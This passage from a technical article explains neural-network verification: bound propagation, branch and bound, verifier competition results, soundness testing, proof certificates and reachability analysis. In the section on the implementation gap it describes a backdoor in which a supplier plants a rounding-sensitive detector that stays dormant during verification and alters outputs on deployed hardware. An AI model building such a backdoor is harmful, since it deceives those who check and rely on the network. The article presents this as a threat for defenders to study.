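As the slope decreases from 1, the bound rises from −0.4 to −0.275 at 0.75 and −0.15 at 0.5, then falls to −0.9 at 0. The best slope is therefore 0.5. If a verifier stops the ascent early, the bound is weaker but still valid.

A linear-programming solver also gives −0.15 when applied to the mixed-integer encoding with each switch allowed to take any value between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues explain that the best slopes always give the same bound as the solver when both methods start from the same l and u. Their method can give a tighter bound because it also adjusts the slopes used to compute l and u. It runs well on graphics processors, unlike linear-programming solvers. Combined with splitting, it was about 30 times as fast as a basic verifier built on such a solver.

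The bound for the example is still negative for every choice of slope, so the verifier has to divide the problem to go further.

### Branch and bound

When a bound does not show whether the property holds, branch and bound chooses an unstable unit and splits the problem into two subproblems, one with the unit on and one with it off. It then bounds each subproblem and splits any whose bound is still negative. The property holds if every remaining subproblem has a positive bound, and a counterexample in any of them disproves it.

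The second unit of the example switches at x = 0, so a split there gives two halves.

For x ≥ 0, the first unit's sum lies in [0.5, 1.5]. Both units are on, and m = x + 0.5 − x + 0.1 = 0.6.

For x < 0, the second unit is off. The first unit's sum lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so m ≥ α(x + 0.5) + 0.1. Setting the slope α to 0 gives m ≥ 0.1.

Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete without splitting the first unit. The choice of slope still matters in the left half, where CROWN's fixed rule would set the slope to 1 because u = |l|, giving a bound of −0.4. Intervals alone would prove the left half but not the right, where they give 0.5 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.4.

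This split was easy to use because the second unit's sum is x itself, so each half is a shorter range. In most networks, a unit's sum mixes many inputs. The inputs that remain after a split then no longer form a box, so bound propagation cannot use the split directly. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that such a split may not tighten the bounds at all, because the method bounds each unit independently.

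Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this by adding the split to the bound with a multiplier β, a number that is never negative. Splitting the example on its first unit shows how. In the "off" case the first unit contributes nothing, and the upper line for the second gives

m ≥ −0.5(x + 1) + 0.1 = −0.5x − 0.4

Over the whole range from −1 to 1 the minimum is −0.9, at x = 1. But the split has already ruled out x = 1, since the first unit is off only when x + 0.5 is negative. Adding β times this negative quantity can only lower the right-hand side, so the bound stays valid:

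m ≥ −0.5x − 0.4 + β(x + 0.5)

Setting β = 0.5 cancels the two terms in x and raises the bound from −0.9 to −0.15. In practice, gradient ascent optimizes β and the slopes together.

The "on" case also ends at −0.15, so both halves need a further split on the second unit, making four subproblems instead of two. In one of them the first unit is off and the second is on, which no input can achieve. The verifier detects that this subproblem is empty because the bound grows without limit as the multipliers increase. Plain CROWN cannot detect this, so Xu and colleagues still had to call a linear-programming solver for such cases. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with the multipliers is both sound and complete.

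The verifier was tested on 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour for each. On average it took 118 seconds and examined about 208,000 subproblems, and it timed out on 3% of the properties. An older verifier that used a linear-programming solver averaged 2,368 seconds and about 1,000 subproblems, and timed out on 36%. The older verifier's developers reported its figures, so part of the difference may be due to hardware. Still, a bound fast enough to compute 200,000 times did better than a slower solver.

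### Learning from contradictions

Plain branch and bound treats its subproblems separately, so the verifier must rediscover the same impossible combination of units in every branch where it turns up. Solvers for logical formulas avoid this with conflict-driven clause learning, in which they respond to each contradiction by recording a rule that prevents it from recurring. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, applies the technique to networks. Its developers describe it in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It came second in that competition.

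The solver has one true-or-false variable for each unstable unit, which records whether the unit is on. It assigns a value, and a second component computes bounds on the network under the assignments so far. Because the query describes a violation, here m ≤ 0, a positive lower bound on m counts as a contradiction. For the example this gives a short proof:

1. The solver sets the second unit to "off". The bound is m ≥ 0.1, which contradicts m ≤ 0, so it records the rule "the second unit is on".
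2. The rule now fixes the second unit as "on" without any further guess. The margin is 0.6, which is again a contradiction. There is no guess left to take back, so no violation exists.

The benefit appears in larger networks. Suppose the two units belong to a network with 20 other unstable units. Once the solver finds that the first unit cannot be off while the second is on, it records the rule "the first unit is on or the second is off". This rule eliminates 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, from the rest of the search.

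The strongest verifier in the contest, α,β-CROWN, combines the methods of the previous sections. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes its related technique, BICCOS, which derives cuts from subproblems that have already been verified. A cut is an extra linear constraint that tightens the bounds in the rest of the search.

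### What makes an instance hard

The number of units in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify, because only unstable units cause splits. If the example's input stays within 0.2 of −0.25, the first unit is always on and the second always off. Intervals alone are then enough to prove that m is at least 0.15. A larger perturbation set makes more units unstable, so the same network can be easy to verify at one value of ε and infeasible at a slightly larger one.

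Loose bounds make this worse in two ways. They can make a stable unit look unstable, and they quickly increase the error of the linear relaxation. A linear-programming solver can bound the ReLU graph from below with two lines, of slopes 0 and 1, which form a triangle with the upper line. If the unit's lower and upper limits are l and u, the triangle's area is u|l|/2, so doubling both limits quadruples it. Errors in the early layers also widen the limits in later ones, so the problem gets worse in deeper networks.

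Whether a verifier can practically split a network's input ranges depends on the number of inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five, so halving each range gives 32 boxes, a manageable number to start with. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and halving each range would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. For this reason, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) splits units instead of inputs, as most verifiers do for images. The search tree still grows exponentially, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) points out, so it is important to choose good splits and tighten the bounds after each one.

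### Recent gains

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in β-CROWN. After a split, the multiplier improves the final bound, but the limits l and u inside the network usually keep their initial values, because recomputing them for every unit in every subproblem takes too much computation. This is why the split on the first unit in the example gave a bound of −0.15 in both halves.

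Clipping uses the split to shrink the input box. When the first unit is off, x lies between −1 and −0.5, so the second unit is off too and m = 0.1. When the first unit is on, x lies between −0.5 and 1. The upper line of the second unit is then ⅔(x + 0.5), and

m ≥ (x + 0.5) − ⅔(x + 0.5) + 0.1 = ⅓(x + 0.5) + 0.1 ≥ 0.1

Two subproblems are now enough for this split as well. "Relaxed" clipping shrinks the box with a simple formula and re-evaluates the stored bounds over the smaller box. On one network, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full recomputation. "Complete" clipping tightens the limits of individual units directly, which gives better bounds but takes longer.

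On the ACAS Xu problems, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 78.6%, from 7.2 million to 1.5 million, and the time from 281 to 169 seconds. The largest reduction in subproblems, 96%, was on a set of stability problems for neural controllers, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On networks from computer systems such as databases, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but almost doubled the time, so the number of subproblems alone is a misleading measure. The clearest benefit was on a hard stability problem for a simulated quadrotor. The verifier finished in about 29 hours with complete clipping, but reached its three-day limit without clipping.

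The next table shows the methods' progress on four image classifiers, measured as the percentage of 200 test images for which each method proved robustness. The results come from experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues. The last column gives the percentage that the network classified correctly both with and without attack, which is the most that any verifier could prove. Each pixel may change by up to 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

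| Network | CROWN | β-CROWN (2021) | Clipping and BICCOS (2025) | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0 | 70.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 35.5 | 44.0 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 23.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 46.5 | 51.5 | 65.0 |

Little is left to prove on the first two networks. The last still has a gap of 13.5 points, and nobody knows whether the images in that gap are robust or the attacks were too weak. Most of the progress on these networks since 2021 comes from the cuts, as BICCOS without clipping already reaches 76.0, 48.5, 48.0 and 51.0%. Clipping contributes more on a larger benchmark, CIFAR-100, where it raises proofs from 121 to 131 out of a possible 168.

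Other recent work concerns the choice of split. Most verifiers score the unstable units with a quick formula and split the best one. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates candidate splits before choosing. In the verifier Marabou, the method selects ten units, tries splits two levels deep for each, and counts how many other units become stable. If a units become stable in one branch and b in the other, the score is ab/(a + b + 1). A split that stabilizes five units in each branch scores about 2.3, while one that stabilizes nine in one branch and one in the other scores only about 0.8, because it leaves the second branch almost as hard as before. Because the simulation is slow, the method uses it only in the top five levels of the search tree, where a bad choice does the most harm.

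The largest reported gain from lookahead, 57% more solved instances, comes from a single benchmark, on which Marabou with one of its standard scoring rules went from 30 solved instances to 47, out of 235. Other lookahead settings solved between 36 and 47 instances on that benchmark. On small MNIST networks, the changes ranged from three fewer solved instances to eleven more. In α,β-CROWN, which already simulates one level of splits, lookahead solved two additional instances across six networks and shortened the solving time on the harder ones by 15 to 24%. Lookahead slows down easy problems. One instance went from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, while a hard one fell from 538 seconds to 66.

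*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a similar gain from its verifier, BMiner, which reduced the average time by 17 to 30% on 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems. Such savings help with problems near the time limit, but the work still grows exponentially, since one additional unstable unit can double it.

### Training for verifiability

Engineers can also make the network easier to verify. How hard a proof is depends on how the weights represent a function, as well as on the function itself. The following network computes exactly the same margin as the example for every x:

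m = 0.6 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x + 0.5))

Interval arithmetic gave −0.9 for the first version but gives the exact answer for this one. The inner unit lies in [0, 1.5], so the outer sum lies in [−1, 0.5], the outer unit lies in [0, 0.5], and m lies in [0.1, 0.6]. Unlike the first version, this one does not subtract two large numbers that depend on the same input.

Training for verifiability steers a network towards weights that make the property easier to prove. Ordinary training reduces the error on each training image. Training for verifiability also computes bounds on the network's scores over the image's perturbation set, and reduces the error for the worst case those bounds allow, in which the correct label gets its lowest possible score and every other label gets its highest. The bounds must be quick to compute because training repeats the calculation millions of times, so intervals and linear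 relaxations are the usual choices. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, can train networks in this way with zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes that preserve some of the dependencies between units.

This differs from adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has altered. Adversarial training helps a network resist attacks but does not necessarily make its robustness provable. The MNIST network in the table, which Wang and colleagues describe as adversarially trained, withstood attacks on 76.5% of the images, but CROWN alone could prove robustness for only 1% of them.

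Training a network to have narrow bounds reduces its accuracy on unaltered inputs. The training has to keep the weights small and avoid units that nearly cancel each other, which leaves less freedom to fit the data. The bounds are also wider than the true range of outputs, so training sacrifices accuracy to rule out outputs that no real input produces. Accuracy falls further as the perturbation set grows. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, networks trained in this way have typically classified only about half of the unaltered test images correctly, whereas ordinary training reaches more than 90%. This drop is usually too large for a classifier of photographs, but it may be acceptable for a small controller with a few inputs, where a simpler function can be good enough.

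### Why attention is harder to bound

Transformers, the networks used in language models and many recent image classifiers, contain attention layers, which determine how strongly each part of the input influences the others. An attention layer multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, converts the resulting scores into weights with the softmax function, and multiplies those weights by other numbers that also depend on the input.

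A ReLU unit has one input and two straight pieces, so a single split makes it exactly linear. A product never becomes linear. If p and q both lie between −1 and 1, the best linear lower bounds on their product are

pq ≥ −p − q − 1 and pq ≥ p + q − 1

At p = q = 0, both lower bounds give −1, although the product is 0. Splitting both ranges in half produces four pieces and reduces the largest error from 1 to ¼, and another round reduces it to 1/16. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because such a network has finitely many units to split, but that argument does not apply here because the error shrinks without ever reaching zero.

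Softmax adds another difficulty because each weight depends on all the scores. With two scores between −1 and 1, each weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. The two weights always add up to 1, but bounding each one separately allows any total from 0.24 to 1.76. The analysis of later layers then has to allow for combinations of weights that cannot occur.

Verifiers can handle small transformers. α,β-CROWN can split functions other than ReLU, at points other than zero. When Zhou and colleagues applied clipping to the contest's vision-transformer problems, the average time per proof fell from 22 to 11 seconds, but the proportion of problems proved rose only from 59% to 61%. Attacks had found no counterexample for the remaining 39%. Brix and colleagues record that in 2024, on the same set of problems, Marabou reported that no counterexample existed in cases where there should have been one.

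## Whether a verifier's answer can be trusted

A verifier is a large program and has bugs, so it can report that it has proved a property that is false. The best public record of how often this happens comes from VNN-COMP, the yearly contest for neural network verifiers.

### The 2026 results

Each problem in the contest consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, such as 116 seconds for ACAS Xu. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chooses between a machine with 64 processor cores and one with fewer cores and a graphics processor. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. On each set of related problems, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100 and the others get proportional scores, so a set of 12 problems counts as much as a set of 1,080.

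In July 2026 thirteen tools competed on 3,373 problems in 24 sets. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the main track:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 2,344 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 2,279 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 1,814 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 1,726 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | 1,150 |
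| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 | 1,056 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 | 1,001 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 | 985 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 665 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 | 650 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 | 489 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 | 451 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 | 0 |

The wrong answers include violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 wrong answers because a last-minute bug made the counterexamples it wrote out invalid.

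α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems. It had also won in 2025, when it solved 2,575 problems in 16 sets. The runner-up, Vibecheck, is new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it gave no wrong answers in the main track.

Penalties for wrong answers decided some of the rankings. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, scored zero on safeNLP, a set of problems about small networks that classify sentences. One of these networks recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the specification requires the same answer for every point in a box around the sentence's paraphrases. NeuralSAT answered 963 of the 1,080 problems correctly, but its 86 wrong answers brought its total to −3,270 points, which counted as zero. Without the penalties, it would have scored about 89 on the set and finished just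 ahead of PyRAT.

The networks range from about 100 parameters, in artificial test problems, to 138 million in VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, some of which allow changes to only a few pixels, but only 123 of 200 for two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. On a set of traffic-sign networks that round most of their weights to −1 or 1, no tool proved any property, though α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems. Even VGG-16 is far smaller than a language model with many billions of parameters.

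Many of the problems are also easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier, solved 46% of the main track with a standard attack followed by CROWN and α-CROWN, without any splitting.

### Proofs that nobody can contradict

Because the contest's judges rarely know the right answers, they count a reported proof as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. A tool can therefore earn credit for a correct verdict without having proved it.

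The clearest case is SobolBox, which samples inputs, searches around those with the most extreme outputs, and reports a proof if all the outputs it has found meet the specification. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". These results still earned full points 204 times, and SobolBox gave only two wrong answers in the main track.

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 problems in the vision transformer set, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and got the top score for the set. When the α,β-CROWN team designed this set, they removed most of the problems for which an attack could find a counterexample. They warn in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT's proofs may be valid, but they need an independent check before anyone relies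 on them, because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets and proved 35 properties on the CIFAR-100 images, where α,β-CROWN proved 127.

Agreement between two tools is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the tools share code or methods. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple compute their bounds with the same software library, and Bright implements the same published methods. An error in those methods could give all three the same wrong answer.

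### A tolerance of one millionth

In 2025 the organisers noticed that some counterexamples violated the specification on one machine but not on another, because the two machines rounded differently. They therefore scored the contest twice. The first scoring accepted a counterexample only if it violated the specification exactly when they ran it again. The second also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to 0.000001. The number of wrong answers rose sharply:

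| Tool | Exact rule | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

NNV's score fell from 796 to 697. The score of nnenum stayed at about 740, so the two tools swapped fifth and sixth place.

The counts of proofs fell by exactly the same amounts, so every additional wrong answer had previously counted as a correct proof. For example, suppose a specification requires the output to stay below 1, and the largest possible output is 0.9999995. A proof is correct, but with the tolerance, the input that produces 0.9999995 also counts as a counterexample, so the tool loses 150 points. Other cases may be real violations that the organisers' machine narrowly failed to reproduce, but the published counts do not separate these from the correct proofs.

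Under the 2026 rules, the input of a counterexample must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime. If the output falls short of violating the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but the counterexample does not count against a tool that reported a proof.

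Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn full points, and this seems to have happened. On a set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. So at least one problem must have both a reported proof and an accepted counterexample, yet none of the three tools lost points. An engineer in this situation should conclude that the network is too close to its limit for the verdict to matter, and either retrain it or ask for a wider margin.

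### Problems with known answers

The other way to catch a faulty verifier is to give it problems whose answers are known. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built one such set, SAT ReLU, from the translation that Katz and colleagues used to show verification is NP-complete. Each of its 100 networks encodes a random 3-SAT formula with 2 to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have a solution, which the verifier should report as a counterexample, and half have none.

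Four tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, answered all 100 problems correctly in 2026. PyRAT answered 89 and made no mistakes. CORA got one wrong. SuperSimple solved 65 but got 14 wrong, and its total for the set was −1,450 points.

SoundnessBench tests whether verifiers report false proofs. In 2025 every problem in it had a counterexample, so a tool could avoid all mistakes by never reporting a proof. The 2026 version also includes properties that hold, and five tools proved the same 14 of them. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 problems and Vibecheck solved 53, but α,β-CROWN scored only 440 points to Vibecheck's 530 because it received a penalty, its only one in the main track. α,β-CROWN's own developers had designed the benchmark. NeuralSAT got eight problems wrong. CORA proved the 14 true properties and left the other 46 problems open, as a sound verifier should when it can't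 settle a problem.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, work from the opposite side. Their framework, VeriStress-GT, generates networks that are certain to be robust but hard to verify. The certainty comes from algebra, so it does not depend on any verifier. One of their constructions uses pairs of units that receive the same sum s but add different constants:

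Γ + ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b > c and Γ > 0

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the first unit is always at least as large as the second, and the margin never falls below Γ. Setting s = x, Γ = 0.1, b = 0.5 and c = 0 gives the two-unit network from the previous section, where interval bounds gave a lower bound of −0.9 on the margin instead of 0.1. Averaging over many such pairs, spread across an image, makes verification harder without changing the correct answer.

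Another construction hides a constant at the start of a large network:

t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β)

Both units are off while x lies between α and β, so the result is always t. If the perturbation set lies inside that range, the rest of the network receives a fixed input, so the network's answer cannot change, however large the network is. Other constructions use convolutional layers that shrink any change to the image, or attention layers in which one part of the input always keeps most of the weight.

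Troxell and colleagues tested five leading verifiers and found several problems with numerical tolerances and one programming bug. If a network is robust by construction, any violation a verifier reports is an error, so there is no need to compare tools to decide which one is right. Exposing a false proof of robustness requires a network with a known counterexample.

One of their constructions is less certain than the others. It uses a mixed-integer program to find the largest change that a network tolerates, then sets epsilon just below that limit. The optimiser also rounds its numbers, and these errors can make a label wrong when epsilon is very close to the limit. *No Soundness in the Real World* cites 2021 work in which Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in this kind of optimiser to make a verifier return a wrong answer.

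Two less demanding checks work on any network. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and compares each unit's value with the bounds it has computed. If the bounds place a unit between 0 and 1 and a real input gives it 1.2, the calculation is wrong, even if the final verdict is right. ReluSplitter, from George Mason University, rewrites a network to have more unstable units while computing the same function. A verifier that proves a property of the original and reports a clear counterexample for the rewritten version has made a mistake on one of them. Passing both checks does not show that a verifier is sound.

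### The implementation gap

Even a bug-free verifier's proof may not apply to the deployed program, because most verifiers reason about a network that calculates with real numbers, while the program rounds after almost every operation. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this difference the implementation gap.

Rounding makes the result of an addition depend on its order. A double-precision number, the more exact of the two common formats, has 53 binary digits, so above 2⁵³ it can represent only even whole numbers. This gives

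(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

In the first line, adding 1 has no effect because the result rounds back to 2⁵³. The second line gives the true answer. Each unit of a network adds up many products, and a graphics processor divides that work among many small processors. The order of the additions can depend on the hardware, the software version and the timing, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

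In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the real-valued network, and practically sound if they hold for the deployed one. They prove that the first does not guarantee the second. The same sum shows why. A careful verifier keeps an interval around each intermediate result and rounds the ends outwards:

First order: 2⁵³ + 1 lies in [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2], so the sum lies in [0, 2]

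Second order: 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ is exactly 0, so the sum lies in [1, 1]

Both intervals contain the true answer, 1. But if the verifier adds in the second order and the deployed program in the first, the program returns 0, which the verifier has ruled out. Using more digits in the verifier does not help, because the deployed program still rounds.

A dishonest supplier can exploit this by building such a sum into the network as a detector, whose value depends on the precision or order of the additions, and connecting it to the outputs with large weights. The detector stays inactive during verification but switches on when the network runs on the customer's hardware, changing its answers for most inputs. Szász and colleagues built networks with such backdoors and tested several well-known verifiers, all of which failed to bound the deployed network's outputs correctly. The attacker must control the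 weights and know a good deal about the customer's system, so the danger is greatest for networks from outside sources.

In an ordinary network, rounding matters mainly when the margin is small. According to a standard result in numerical analysis, if a program adds n numbers in any order, the error is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision, the format the ACAS Xu networks use. For 51 numbers no larger than 1, the bound is about 0.00015, which is small compared with most differences between scores, although errors can grow from layer to layer. In half precision, which saves memory and time, u is about 0.0005 and the same bound is about 1.2, larger than many margins. Many chips reduce this problem by adding half-precision products in a more precise format.

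### Closing the gap

One remedy is to widen every sum by this worst-case error, so that the verifier's bounds hold for every order of addition. In the example with 2⁵³, the error bound is about 4, so the interval [1, 1] becomes [−3, 5], which includes the 0 that the deployed program returns. The verifier would then return "don't know" for the malicious network instead of a false proof. However, the wider sums loosen the bounds on every network, including benign ones, and so cause more splits and timeouts.

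Bounds that are exact for every order of operations would be tighter, but there are too many orders to try. A program can add ten numbers in more than 34 million ways. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on ordinary processors. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound when the order of operations can vary.

Engineers can also change the deployed program to use fixed-point arithmetic, in which numbers are whole multiples of a small unit such as 1/1024. Unless a result is too large to store, addition is exact and the order of additions doesn't affect the sum. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error of each step has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising route to practical soundness. It suits small controllers, which often use it already because it runs on cheap chips.

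A third option is to verify the program's source code instead of the abstract network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) introduces NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 problems in plain C, and uses it to test eight verifiers for ordinary software. The problems range from single activation functions and layers to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. C code specifies the order of the additions, so a proof can account for each rounding, as long as the compiler does not rearrange the operations. However, the verifier then has to reason about every addition as a rounded step. VGG-16, which several tools in the contest can handle as an abstract network, is about 800 times as large as the largest network in this set.

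None of these remedies corrects a bug in the verifier.

### Proof certificates

Unlike a counterexample, a reported proof usually comes with nothing that others can check. A proof certificate records the steps of the proof in a form that a small, separate program can check.

The two-unit network shows what a certificate contains. Its margin is m = y₁ − y₂ + 0.1, where y₁ = ReLU(x + 0.5) and y₂ = ReLU(x), and the verifier has to rule out m ≤ 0. The certificate records one split, on the second unit, and a short calculation for each case:

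Second unit on: y₂ = x and y₁ ≥ x + 0.5, so m ≥ (x + 0.5) − x + 0.1 = 0.6

Second unit off: y₂ = 0 and y₁ ≥ 0, so m ≥ 0.1

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input, that each inequality follows from the definition of ReLU, and that the sums are right. It does not have to search, and it can calculate with exact fractions. In a larger proof, each case comes with a list of multipliers that set how much of each inequality to add. If the verifier rounded a multiplier badly or chose the wrong one, the sum fails to rule out a violation and the checker rejects the certificate. A bug in the verifier therefore cannot make the checker accept a false proof, though it can leave a true property unproved.

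This would settle the doubts about the contest. ACT's 200 proofs for the vision transformers would either pass or fail the check, and SobolBox, which has no proofs to record, would score no points for its guesses. Engineers could also use fast code for graphics processors without having to trust its rounding.

The main drawback of certificates is their size. Wang and colleagues' verifier needed about 208,000 subproblems for an average CIFAR-10 property, and roughly half of these would be final cases in a certificate. If each case needs 1,000 multipliers, a single certificate contains about 100 million numbers. Attention layers add a further difficulty, because the checker also needs justified bounds for products and softmax.

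Isac and colleagues published a way to produce proofs for neural networks in 2022, and groups working on NeuralSAT and other verifiers have since added their own. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for the contest, so tools do not yet have to supply them. Verification of ordinary software is further ahead. Its yearly contest evaluates both verifiers and validators, which are programs that check the evidence verifiers produce, according to *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026).

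A certificate is valid only for the query that the checker reads. If a checker misreads a strict inequality in the specification, it may accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The certificate also doesn't cover the gap between the mathematical model and its implementation unless its inequalities include the rounding errors.

### Proving the certifier correct

Instead of checking each answer, one can prove once that the program which produces the answers is correct. Developers write such a program in a language like Dafny or Lean, which includes a proof checker. For a program that certifies local robustness, the theorem would be:

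if certify(f, x, ε) returns "robust", then f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

Once a verifier program has been proved correct, it needs no certificates, and its answers are as trustworthy as the theorem and the proof checker. But the fastest verifiers combine tens of thousands of lines of code with graphics processors and commercial optimisers, none of which comes with a proof. A verifier with a correctness proof usually has to use a simpler method with looser bounds, and its developers have to repair the proof whenever they change the code.

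It is often better to prove only the certificate checker correct and leave the search to unverified tools, because the checker is short and rarely changes, while developers can keep improving the search. Certificates are still slow to produce and store, so a verified certifier may be preferable for a system that must certify many inputs while running.

### When AI writes the verifier or the proof

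The main obstacle to verified software has been the labour of writing proofs, much of which language models now do. They can write a program together with a proof that it meets its formal specification, though they succeed far more often in some proof languages than in others. A wrong proof does little harm because the proof checker rejects it and the model can try again.

An AI agent wrote most of Vibecheck, but no proof that the verifier is sound. Vibecheck's results in the main track are excellent, and it lost no points on SoundnessBench, whereas the winner did. These results still have the usual limits of testing, especially for problems that no other tool has answered. If Vibecheck also produced certificates, trust in its answers would not depend on who or what wrote it.

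Even when proofs are easier to produce, people still have to check what was proved. A program that never returns "robust" satisfies the theorem above. If f stands for the real-valued network, the theorem also does not cover the program on the customer's machine, which uses rounded arithmetic. A proof checker accepts the proof in both cases, so a reviewer has to read the theorem and judge whether it rules out the failures that matter.

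Another way to look for such gaps is to attack the verified code. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes such an experiment on lean-zip, a library for compressed files whose developers proved its code correct in Lean. The experimenter removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to unverified C code, then asked the AI agent Claude to find bugs in what was left. The experimenter hid the theorems to keep Claude from assuming the code had no bugs and giving up early. An engineer could test a verified certifier similarly by asking an agent for a network and two nearby inputs that the certifier declares safe but the deployed program labels differently. Running the program on both inputs would be enough to confirm the find.

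## Proving the behaviour of systems that contain a network

The ACAS Xu properties concern single outputs of the network. A proof that two aircraft stay apart has to cover the whole flight, because each command changes the inputs from which the network computes the next one.

### From one answer to a loop

Engineers call the controlled system the plant and describe it with an equation of motion:

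ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u)

Here x is the state, such as positions and speeds, ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the command. At fixed intervals the network receives the current state and computes a new command, which usually stays constant until the next interval. A simulation follows one starting state through this loop. Reachability analysis follows a whole set:

1. Describe the set of all possible starting states.
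2. Bound the network's commands over that set, for example with linear relaxation.
3. Bound every state the plant can pass through before the next command.
4. Check whether any of these states is unsafe, then return to step 2 with the set at the end of the interval.

If the computed reachable sets never touch the unsafe region, no starting state leads there within the time considered. The computed sets are usually larger than the true reachable sets, so if they overlap the unsafe region, the system may still be safe unless the tool also finds a real trajectory that enters it.

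The excess tends to grow, because each step starts from the enlarged set that the previous step produced. Suppose a vehicle is x metres off its path, with x between −1 and 1, and each command removes half the error:

N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

next x = x − ½N(x)

The network N returns x itself, so the error halves at every step and is below a millimetre after ten. Interval arithmetic treats x and N(x) as independent, so it includes the case where x = 1 and N(x) = −1, and it bounds the next x between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the interval runs from about −58 to 58 metres.

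### Star sets

A star set preserves the connection between state and command. It has a centre c, generators v₁ to vₘ, which are directions in which the state can vary, and linear constraints on how far it can vary along them:

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, for all α with Pα ≤ q

Each row of P and q is one linear inequality. For the vehicle, the centre is 0, the only generator is 1, and the constraints are −1 ≤ α ≤ 1.

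A layer's weighted sums turn c into Wc + b and each generator v into Wv. They leave the constraints unchanged, so this step is exact. If a ReLU unit can be on or off, the exact method splits the star in two and adds a constraint to each copy, in this example α ≥ 0 and α ≤ 0. In both copies N(x) = α, so the next state is α − ½α = ½α, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The approximate method keeps a single star and adds a new variable for the unit's output, confined to the triangle around the ReLU graph. It gives the same range here.

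In larger networks, the exact method can produce exponentially many stars. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on 20 instances of the third ACAS Xu property. The exact method proved 8, found 3 violations and ran out of time on 9, and took 58 seconds on average. The approximate method proved 10, found 3 violations and left 7 undecided, and took 0.7 seconds on average.

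### NNV3, a research tool that matured

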